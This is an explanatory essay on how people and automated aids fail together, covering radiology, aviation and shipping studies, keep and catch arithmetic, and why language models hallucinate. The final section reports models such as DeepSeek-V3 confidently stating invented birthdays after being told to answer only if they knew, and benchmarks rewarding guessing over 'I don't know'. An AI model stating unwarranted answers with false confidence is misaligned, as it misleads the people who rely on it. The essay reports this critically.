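# How people and machines fail together when they share a decision

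## What does it mean for a person and a machine to fail together?

In a hybrid decision system, a person and a machine both contribute to one decision. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has outlined suspicious regions, a judge deciding on bail receives a computed risk score, or a loan officer sees a recommendation to lend or refuse. Usually the machine answers first and the person makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared systems across 106 experiments and found this order in more than 95% of the systems. Such systems are appealing because people and machines have different strengths, so each ought to make up for some of the other's mistakes. Research on how these pairs go wrong began in aviation and has since spread to medicine and many other fields.

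*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of ten readers in the British National Health Service's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They interpreted 60 mammograms twice, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks regions it rates as suspicious. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the tool got wrong, including 14 cancers that it missed. The median reader caught 71% of those cancers unaided but only 39% with the tool, so the share missed by both reader and tool rose from about 29% to about 61%.

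The study had only ten readers, and all of them did the unaided round first, so the tool's effect can't be separated from anything else that changed over the six weeks. Still, the readers did much worse with the tool, even though seeing the same images again should, if anything, have helped them.

An unwarranted output is a machine answer whose content or expressed confidence goes beyond the evidence behind it. A wrong answer is not necessarily unwarranted, since a forecaster who gives 90% odds of rain should expect a dry day one time in ten. The breast tool marked any region that scored at least 10 on a scale from 0 to 100, so an unmarked image meant only that no region had reached 10. Presenting that image as an all-clear would claim more than the scores support. Numbers can also mislead. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist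 Filippo Pesapane warns that an output of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of malignancy. Fluent prose from a language model may mislead more strongly than numbers do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

On the person's side, much depends on status, the standing or expertise that others attribute to a person or machine, deserved or not. Experimenters can create it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues first showed radiologists ten mammograms with only correct suggestions, to establish the system's credibility, and then mixed in wrong ones. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a working AI product, though no such product was used.

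Status encourages deference, which means adopting another's judgement because of who or what gave it, without testing its content. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, contains what looks like a pure instance. When the AI's estimate was wrong, trainees sometimes put the image in the right diagnostic category but then chose the patient's next step to fit the AI's estimate, even though it contradicted their own categorisation. They did so in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly.

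Premature closure is settling on an answer before the available evidence justifies it. Taib and colleagues tracked readers' eyes and found that readers using the tool looked slightly less at the cancers it missed, with 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 when unaided. That fits with readers ending their search early. But the fixation rate fell by about 6%, while the share of cancers found fell by 32 points, so some readers probably looked straight at the tumour and dismissed it.

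Many of these failures are cases of automation bias, which means relying on an automated aid instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. The person may miss a problem that the machine did not flag (an omission error), as with the unmarked cancers, or act on the machine's wrong advice (a commission error). *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* shows how commission errors begin. Inexperienced readers rated brain scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Very experienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings in both cases.

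People also make the opposite error and reject a machine that is right, which can do just as much harm. And pairing often helps. Even in the British breast study, readers did better with the tool on the 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked. The median reader correctly cleared 39% of them with the tool and 21% unaided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, describes one normal mammogram on which the tool displayed three false marks. Six of ten readers flagged that image unaided, but only two did when they saw the marks. (The marks carried low scores, 35% and 10%, which may have reassured people.) RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, reported in 2025 that 12 radiologists reading mammograms from 150 women detected cancer more accurately with AI support.

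A reader can do worse on the cases that the machine gets wrong and still do better overall. Pesapane compares the British result with a study from the following week, in which AI raised general radiologists' detection rate towards that of specialists, and concludes that one has to evaluate the clinician and the model together. This conclusion doesn't settle what their joint performance should be compared with.

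### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says that a person and a machine failed together may mean any of these:

- The pair did worse than its better member.
- The pair did worse than the person alone. This is impairment.
- The pair did worse than both.
- The pair made more joint errors, cases that the person and the machine both get wrong, than two independent judges would.

A pair that does worse than both of its members has done worse than the person, and a pair that does worse than the person has done worse than its better member. Neither inference is true in reverse. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate machines on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the machine 73% and the pair 69%, so the pair did worse than the machine but 14 points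 better than the person alone. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the machine 73% and the pair 90%. When a pair is more accurate than either member alone, as in the bird task, the result is called complementarity.

Research papers can blur the difference between doing worse than the better member of a pair and doing worse than both. Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs, on average, beat people alone but fell short of the better member. Yet their discussion describes the pairs as "worse than either the human alone or the AI alone", which many readers will take to mean worse than both. In *AutoAnalysis*, a follow-up on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat the finding and the ambiguity, writing that the pairs "underperformed either humans or AI working alone". Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution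 When AI Is Allowed*, summarise the earlier result more clearly, saying that pairs often fall short of the better of the two.

Papers also use the technical terms differently. Vaccaro and colleagues call complementarity "synergy", and use "augmentation" for a pair that beats the person alone. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) uses "complementarity" for a weaker condition, that the final decisions are better than the machine's alone. A pair could meet that condition and still do worse than the person alone.

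Which comparison matters depends on what someone is deciding. Where law or ethics requires a person to make the decision, the alternative is that person working without the machine, so the main concern is impairment. A firm that could give the whole job to the machine should compare the team with its better member. Joint errors matter most to anyone relying on the person as a safeguard, the "last line of defense against AI failures" in a phrase that Schoeffer and colleagues quote.

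Suppose a person errs on 15% of cases and a machine on 10%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1.5% of cases (15% of 10%). The rate can be higher in real pairs because the same cases are hard for both, or because the person saw the machine's wrong answer and followed it. People who overlook the shared difficulty and treat agreement as independent confirmation commit correlation neglect.

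### The arithmetic of a pair

Every case falls into one of two groups: the machine is right, or it is wrong. Call the machine's accuracy *a*. The keep rate is the share of cases the machine gets right in which the final decision is also right. The catch rate is the share of cases the machine gets wrong in which the final decision is nonetheless right. Then:

**pair accuracy = *a* × keep rate + (1 − *a*) × catch rate**

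This sum is arithmetic and assumes nothing about psychology. Schoeffer and colleagues express it as final accuracy being correct adherence plus correct overrides. Both rates concern whether the final decision is right. If there are only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one gives the right one, but if there are more, a doctor can replace the machine's wrong diagnosis with another wrong one, which does not count as a catch.

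Knowing how often people follow the machine is not enough to fill in the formula. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with ten yes-or-no decisions on which the machine is right seven times, and a person who accepts seven of its ten answers. If those are the seven right ones, the final score is 100%. If the person accepts all three wrong answers and only four of the right ones, it is 40%. The amount of trust is identical in the two cases, and what differs is where the person placed it. (Researchers call the error of accepting wrong advice over-reliance and the error of rejecting right advice under-reliance, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines them, and the person who scores 40% commits both.)

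When does the pair beat the machine? Subtract *a* from the formula, and what remains is

(1 − *a*) × catch rate − *a* × (1 − keep rate).

A person who reviews a machine's answers can catch its errors but can also overturn its correct answers. The pair outperforms the machine alone exactly when the person catches more errors than they overturn correct answers.

Improving on an accurate machine is harder than it looks, because the machine makes few errors for a person to catch and gives many correct answers that the person could wrongly override. A machine that is right 90% of the time gives nine right answers for every wrong one. On a yes-or-no task, the person must therefore be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one for the pair to be more accurate than the machine alone. If the machine is right 99% of the time, the person must be more than 99 times as likely.

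People can do much worse than the machine advising them, even when that machine is a weaker one. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system designed to be right on exactly 75% of the listings. The participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials. They corrected an error in 9.7% of all trials and overturned a correct answer in 20.8%. They were right about 64% of the time, some 11 points below what they would have scored by always agreeing with the machine. The experiment can't show whether they would have done better or worse without the advice, because everyone received it.

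Doctors who are equally accurate alone can perform differently when they work with the same machine. In an invented example, three doctors, Ames, Bose and Cole, are each right 85% of the time alone, and each works with a machine that is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 cases, the machine gets 900 right and 100 wrong.

Ames has a keep rate of 97% and a catch rate of 60%. She overturns 27 of the machine's correct answers and catches 60 of its errors. The pair gets 933 cases right, or 93.3%, which is better than either she or the machine does alone.

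Bose has a keep rate of 92% and a catch rate of 10%. He overturns 72 correct answers and catches only 10 errors, so the pair scores 83.8%, which is worse than either the machine or Bose alone.

A man who is right 85% of the time can consult a machine that is right 90% of the time and end up right only 83.8% of the time. Suppose that, alone, he is equally accurate on the 900 cases the machine gets right and the 100 it gets wrong. Then he gets 765 of the 900 right and 85 of the 100. With the machine, he gets 828 of the 900, a gain of 63, and 10 of the 100, a loss of 75. His accuracy rises slightly on many cases but falls sharply on a few, which leaves him with 12 fewer correct answers overall.

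Cole accepts nearly everything, with a keep rate of 99% and a catch rate of 10%. She overturns 9 correct answers and catches 10 errors. The pair scores 90.1%, achieving complementarity by a tenth of a percentage point over the machine.

If the person's and the machine's errors were independent, each pair would make 15 joint errors in 1,000. Ames's pair makes 40, because she lets through 40 of the machine's 100 errors, and Bose's and Cole's pairs make 90 each. So even Ames's pair, which comfortably beats both of its members, makes more than twice as many joint errors as a planner who assumed independence would expect. This doesn't mean that Ames should work alone, but her 93.3% doesn't show that she is an independent check on the machine either.

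### A pair can look good and be fragile

The machine's accuracy might then drop from 90% to 70%, for example because the hospital buys a new scanner or the patients change. We assume for now that the doctors still keep its correct answers and catch its errors at the same rates as before.

| Doctor (85% alone) | Keep rate | Catch rate | Pair, machine at 90% | Pair, machine at 70% | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
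| Ames | 97% | 60% | 93.3% | 85.9% | 7.4 |
| Bose | 92% | 10% | 83.8% | 67.4% | 16.4 |
| Cole | 99% | 10% | 90.1% | 72.3% | 17.8 |

Ames's pair is still a little better than Ames alone. Cole's pair has fallen almost 13 points below Cole alone, although it remains slightly better than the machine. The gap between the two pairs' scores was about three points before the change and is nearly 14 after it.

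Fragility is how far the pair's accuracy falls when the machine's accuracy falls. Rearranging the formula shows what determines it:

pair accuracy = catch rate + *a* × (keep rate − catch rate)

If the keep and catch rates stay fixed, each point of accuracy the machine loses lowers the pair's accuracy by (keep rate − catch rate) points. That is 0.97 − 0.60 = 0.37 points for Ames, 0.82 for Bose and 0.89 for Cole. A person who accepts everything has a keep rate of 100% and a catch rate of zero, so the pair loses as much accuracy as the machine does. A person who ignores the machine, and is equally accurate on the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong, has a fragility of zero but gets no help. The ideal partner, who keeps every right answer and catches every wrong one, also has a fragility of zero, so a person can get help without being fragile. Fragility comes from accepting the machine's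 answers without being able to tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

A high average can therefore mislead. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* similarly argues that people who do well with an accurate system by accepting all its suggestions are merely complying with it. Cole does this. When the machine is 90% accurate, her pair ranks above Bose's and above the machine, but it is the most fragile of the three pairs. Its accuracy drops below her unaided 85% once the machine's falls below about 84%. Ames's pair does not reach that point until the machine's accuracy is below about 68%.

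This happened in the car-price experiment. Mishra and colleagues compared a plain display, which gave only the AI's overall verdict, with a richer one that added separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation. The keep rate was 67.8% with the plain display and 77.4% with the richer one, while the catch rate was 43.8% and 35.4%. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, and the gap between the two rates grew from 24 points to 42. The richer display made people agree with the AI more, with no sign that they were better at picking out its errors.

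The richer display can still be the better choice. With those rates, the formula puts it ahead until the machine's accuracy, *a*, falls below about 47%, which is worse than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question. Fragility measures how much a pair stands to lose, but whether that matters depends on how likely the machine is to deteriorate, by how much, and whether anyone would notice.

Noticing the machine's decline matters because the calculation held the rates fixed, and real rates may move as the machine changes. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people quickly over-rely on automation that performs well and under-rely on automation that performs poorly. A doctor who sees the machine make a few mistakes will presumably start checking more, which should raise the catch rate and lower the keep rate. The doctor's own 85% may also change if whatever made the cases harder for the machine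 made them harder for people too. So the right-hand side of the table best describes a decline that nobody has spotted yet. Pesapane thinks such declines are a real danger in radiology, where a tool that was accurate at installation can become less accurate without the usual signs of malfunction. Spotting the decline does not immediately restore the pair's performance. If Cole grew suspicious and her rates moved to 90% and 50%, the pair would score 78% with the weakened machine, which is better than 72.3% but still seven points below Cole alone.

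## What did studies of pilots, operators and radiologists with older automation find?

Much of the research on people who supervise machines starts from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator steps in when something goes wrong. Designers often automate such plants because they think operators are unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they understand well enough. The operator is left with the rest, which usually means watching the computer and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both of these tasks.

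She cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks, and few people keep checking an alarm that has worked for months. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

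Even an attentive operator can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the plant uses the computer because it weighs more factors, and faster, than a person could. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But the plant brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, so it is unclear why the same judgement should be good enough to approve the result.

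Taking over is hard for other reasons. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while one who is out of practice overshoots and sets it swinging around the target. They then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections. Knowledge of the plant also fades with disuse, and an operator who has only been watching lacks an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must suddenly take over from a computer has no such time to prepare, and probably faces an unusual situation that demands more skill than normal running. The computer may also have hidden the problem by compensating for a drift until it no longer could.

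A more reliable machine can therefore leave its supervisor less capable. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training people. In effect, she was predicting a low catch rate that would tend to fall as the machine improved. Her paper was mostly reasoning, backed by scattered studies, and did not measure how often people fail in this way. Experimenters set out to measure it over the next two decades.

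### Watching a steady machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. For one group, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For the other, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

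After about 20 minutes, people working with the routine whose reliability stayed constant had become much worse at noticing its failures. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) report detection rates of 33% with constant reliability and 82% with variable reliability. The consistency that buyers generally want from automation made people less watchful here.

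The researchers also tested people whose only task was to monitor the system. These people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. So the failures were easy enough to see, and participants in the main experiment missed them because they were attending to steering and fuel. This complicates Bainbridge's argument a little. People may be unable to watch a quiet display for hours, but if they have other work to do, their monitoring can become poor within half an hour.

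### False warnings and missing ones

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested professional pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, during which the display that alerts crews to engine trouble falsely reported a fire. Before the flights, the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators would also show a real engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Some later remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown.

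Shutting down an engine because of one warning may be reasonable, since an airliner can fly without it and a real fire could kill everyone on board. The false memories are harder to defend, because they suggest that some pilots believed they had confirmed the warning, rather than knowingly accepting the risk of acting on a single indicator. Aviation Today offers another explanation for why pilots follow a computer despite conflicting evidence. A pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that he has missed something, rather than that the computer is wrong. This fits Bainbridge's point about operators who lack a current picture of the process.

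The pilot study couldn't show what the same people would have done without an aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) made that comparison with students in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, and Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these participants that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right.

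The experiment included 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a false instruction on the other six. The table shows how many events the average participant got right.

| Type of event | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a false instruction | 6.0 | 2.1 |
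| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

People without the aid received no false instructions. Based on the report's averages, those with the aid followed almost two-thirds of the six they received, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one of them resisted all six, and 23% followed all six.

Over all 100 events, participants with the aid did better than those without it. The published abstract says the opposite, which is true of the events that the aid failed to announce. The pair had a keep rate of 94% and a catch rate of 47%, so its overall accuracy was five points above the unaided person's and less than a point above the aid's own 88%. This is slight complementarity, much like Dr Cole's in the invented example. Both results matter because the omission errors alone would make the aid seem harmful, while the total doesn't show how badly people handled its failures.

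In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether adding a second person would reduce these errors. They gave a similar task to 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the individuals did. Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six false instructions. The second member of each pair also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which represented a co-pilot's other duties, so the study doesn't show whether a partner with no other work would help.

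The researchers also varied the training. Participants who had learned only that they could verify the aid's instructions followed, on average, 3.84 of the six false ones. Neither telling participants that they must verify the instructions nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one significantly reduced this number. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced it to 2.59, but made no difference to omission errors. This seems natural, because a missing instruction, unlike a false one, gives people nothing to check and no cue to look.

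### Computer-aided mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) raised the same problem in hospitals. These programs marked areas of a mammogram that might contain cancer and left the interpretation to the reader. One of them, R2 ImageChecker, marked around 90% of cancers in an early evaluation, but it put an average of two marks on each case, most of which must have been false. In a British trial, 50 readers interpreted 180 cases with and without it. The tool made no significant difference to the share of cancers they detected or the share of healthy women they cleared. However, it had missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few to show how readers respond when it misses one.

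In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled 60 new cases that included 30 cancers. The tool had missed 20 of these cancers, either leaving the mammogram unmarked or marking the wrong place. All 20 readers had taken part in an earlier trial, and the researchers made the new cases resemble the earlier ones so that readers wouldn't notice that the tool was performing much worse. The readers detected only 52% of the cancers.

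This surprised the researchers. They had not planned a comparison group, so they couldn't tell whether the tool had misled people or the cancers were hard to see. They then showed the same cases, without the tool's marks, to 19 other readers, who detected significantly more cancers. The difference was largest for cancers the tool had missed. Parasuraman and Manzey report that, on mammograms the tool had left unmarked, readers detected 46% of cancers without the tool and 21% with it.

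The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. If anything, the difference should have favoured the group with the tool, because 12 of its 20 readers were radiologists, the most highly qualified readers in the study, compared with 6 of the 19 who worked without it. The result is what one would expect from a fragile pair, since readers had got used to a tool that missed about three cancers in ten and then, without warning, had to work with one that missed two in three.

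Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the original trial's data to see whether its flat average concealed something similar. They measured the difficulty of each cancer by the share of readers who missed it unaided. They measured each reader's ability as the share of cancers the reader recalled for further tests minus the share of healthy cases the reader recalled. Someone who guessed would score 0 and a perfect reader would score 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers then used regression to estimate how the tool changed the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty.

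The tool raised detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 less able readers, or about 32 extra detections in 1,980 readings. For the six most able, it lowered detection of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points, or about 13 lost detections in 90 readings. A small benefit across many readings could therefore easily hide a large harm in a few. A likely reason for the difference is that the tool tended to miss the same cancers that people found difficult. Most readers would have missed many of those anyway, but the best readers would have found more of them without the tool.

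This evidence is weaker than the precise figures suggest, because it depends on six people and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data. Readers who scored highest without the tool may also have been partly lucky, and if so they would tend to score lower the second time even if the tool had no effect. The researchers checked for this and thought it unlikely to matter much. The same kind of chance variation should also have made the hardest cancers look easier on a second reading, which would have made the tool seem better than it was.

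False marks caused trouble too. Patient Care Online's *Computer-Aided Reading of Mammograms Crashes* reported a study of more than 429,000 mammograms by Joshua Fenton and colleagues. The study found that after American centres introduced CAD, radiologists cleared a smaller share of healthy women and biopsies rose by 20%. Many radiologists disputed the study's design and conclusions, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists pan study critical of computer-aided detection*, although prominent ones agreed that misuse of the technology was a worry and that nobody knew how common it was. One way to misuse CAD is to look at its marks before examining the films. The British trial's organisers had told readers to examine the films first, but radiologists in a busy clinic may not do so.

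### Two accidents

Accident investigations can't measure how often people fail, but they can show how a failure unfolds. On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose within an hour of departure. The receiver gave a brief alarm and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. After that, only two small abbreviations on the receiver's display indicated the change. The autopilot could not distinguish these estimates from satellite positions and steered by them for more than 30 hours.

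During that time, the officers regularly plotted the ship's position on a chart, but they took the positions from the same receiver. They didn't check them against a separate radio-navigation system on the bridge, which could have revealed the error. On the second evening, the chief officer was expecting a buoy that marked the approach to Boston. An object appeared on the radar at about the right time and place, so he took it for that buoy. It was probably a different one, miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. Lookouts then reported unexpected lights and, later, blue and white water ahead, but the second officer held his course. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was, but nobody was hurt.

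The system gave the officers an estimated position that looked like a measured one. They accepted it and plotted it every hour, which felt like checking. They noticed at least one of the later cues but interpreted it to fit the position they already believed. The Safety Board blamed the officers' over-reliance on the automation, but also the design of the bridge system, the operating procedures and the cruise line's training.

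The crew of an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait had far less time to decide, about a minute. On 23 March 2003 their system classified a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The jet did not answer the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not easily consult the wider air-defence network. They fired, killing both airmen.

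According to the British board of inquiry, the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operations were largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft. *Royal Majesty*'s officers had many hours and several independent ways to discover the error, whereas the Patriot crew were nominally in control but had little with which to contradict the machine.

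### Is it fair to call people complacent?

Researchers often call poor monitoring of automation "complacency", a word that suggests laziness or smugness. Around 2000, the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that it might be neither. Attention is limited, so a sensible person gives little of it to something that rarely fails. Suppose that missing a failure is 50 times as bad as having to make a check. Checking every case is then worthwhile only if the machine fails more than once in 50 cases. If it fails once in 1,000, a rational person will check only occasionally and will miss most of the failures. To prove that someone monitored badly, researchers would therefore have to show that the person checked less often than they should have, not just that they missed a failure.

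Parasuraman and Manzey largely accept that requirement. They treat complacency as checking less often than some reasonable standard, with a measurable effect on performance, and they explain it by how people divide their attention between competing tasks. Experts show it as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. They see automation bias as an overlapping problem that also depends on attention and that training and instructions cannot prevent. The results from the students who learned about the two kinds of error are slightly more hopeful. Training reduced their commission errors by about a third, but they still followed more than two false instructions in six.

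The 1999 experiment gives some support to each side. Participants with the aid did better overall, so relying on it to some extent was sensible. On average they underestimated it, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. But if relying on the aid had saved them attention, they should have steered better or reported less effort than those without it, and they did neither. Those who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds. A correlation among 39 people can't show which came first, but it fits poorly with the view that they had simply calculated when checking was worthwhile.

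The objection is strongest as a point about blame. The National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* (2014) notes that automated systems in aviation can fail when the demands on them are greatest, which is when people need them most, and that people often get the blame. But a pair can perform badly even when the person's reliance on the machine was reasonable, and a designer still has to care about how the pair performs. Researchers have not settled the psychology of automation bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, still distinguish between accounts that treat it as a mental shortcut and accounts that treat it as too much trust.

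### From alarms to arguments

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, applies the concept of automation bias to AI systems. There is a good case for doing this in mammography. The drop that Taib and colleagues found in 2026, when British readers used a modern AI tool on cancers the tool had missed, is close to the pattern Alberdi and colleagues found two decades earlier. The older study compared different groups of readers, while the newer one tested the same readers in a fixed order, so neither study's flaw can explain the other's result.

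The case is weaker for language models, because their answers are usually harder to check than those of the older aids. The students in the flight experiments could check the aid by glancing at gauges they knew were accurate. Someone who asks a model whether a contract is enforceable usually has no such gauge, and may have to redo much of the work to check the answer. People followed almost two-thirds of false instructions when checking took a glance, so it would be optimistic to expect them to do better when it takes an hour. But they might also be warier of a system they can't easily check, and we can't tell from the old experiments whether they would be.

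Unlike an alarm, a model can also give reasons for its answer. A careful reader may find a faulty step in them, but they can also persuade readers even when the answer is wrong. In the car-price experiment, adding explanations and separate assessments made people accept more of the AI's answers, including wrong ones. An older aid that missed a problem gave no signal, while a model that misses one may still produce a page of relevant advice that seems complete.

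In the 1993 experiment, people stayed alert when the automation's reliability varied, but they could see its malfunctions on their displays if they looked. A language model's reliability can change from one question to the next without any visible change in its prose, so that variation is unlikely to keep people watchful.

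## Why do machines give answers that look better supported than they are?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first fit it to an enormous collection of text (pretraining), then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers (post-training). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining gives models a tendency to state falsehoods, and that post-training leaves much of that tendency in place because of how developers test their models. The paper uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, which is one kind of unwarranted output.

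DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

Pretraining text contains many sentences that give someone's birthday, so a model learns that a date follows the words "was born on". It also learns Einstein's birthday, because that one appears often. An obscure person's birthday may appear once or never, and the model can't work it out from other people's birthdays. But a model that imitates the text well will still complete a sentence about that person's birth with a date, even if it hasn't learned the right one, because such sentences nearly always contain a date.

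Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. In their test, half the statements are valid and half are errors, and the probability the model assigns to each statement counts as its verdict. They prove that the model makes errors in writing at least roughly twice as often as it misjudges statements on this test. Models rarely misjudge spelling, so they can also write with few spelling errors. But a model can do no better than chance on birthdays missing from its training text, so it misjudges about half the statements about them. Doubling that rate gives an error rate near 100%, so nearly every such birthday the model states will be wrong.

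We can estimate how many facts are missing from the training text by counting those that appear exactly once. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear just once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Mistakes in the text can raise the error rate further.

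Not every model has to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Pretraining doesn't produce such a program because it would imitate human writing poorly. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, and concludes that developers can only manage hallucination. The two positions are compatible, since a model that can't answer every question correctly could still decline those it would get wrong. Post-training could in principle teach it to do so.

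### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 25% chance of being right therefore averages a quarter of a point by guessing and zero by abstaining. Guessing has a higher average score even when the chance of being right is as small as 1 in 365, as with a birthday.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions. On the other 40, one outputs "I don't know" and the other guesses, with a 25% chance of being right each time. The table shows their scores under the usual rule and under a rule that takes off three points for each wrong answer.

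| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Model that guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |

Under the usual scoring, the model that guesses ranks first, although it has made 30 false statements and the other model has made none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, or standard tests, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood.

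They propose penalizing wrong answers so that guessing is worthwhile only above a stated level of confidence, *t*. A wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so for a threshold of 75% it would lose 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with probability *p* of being right then expects *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 points from answering, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 75%. The instructions would state the threshold, so the same model could be cautious on one test and bolder on another.

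The calculation proves that the incentive exists, but not how much of the problem it causes. Benchmark scores influence a model mostly through its developers, who tend to keep whichever version scores higher. Human raters have a similar effect because they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. On multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before this training, but less closely afterwards. This fits their argument, but the comparison can't separate the effect of benchmarks from that of raters. Web search reduces hallucinations, but the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

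### Wrong answers sound like right ones

Someone who is unsure of a person's birthday may show it by pausing, saying "I think" or giving a vague answer such as "some time in autumn". A model's wrong answers often lack these signs because the model can write fluently about a fact it hasn't learned. Every sentence in its training text helps it learn grammar and tone, but perhaps only one gives a little-known person's birthday. Developers could train a model to express doubt in such cases, but the usual benchmarks give them little reason to.

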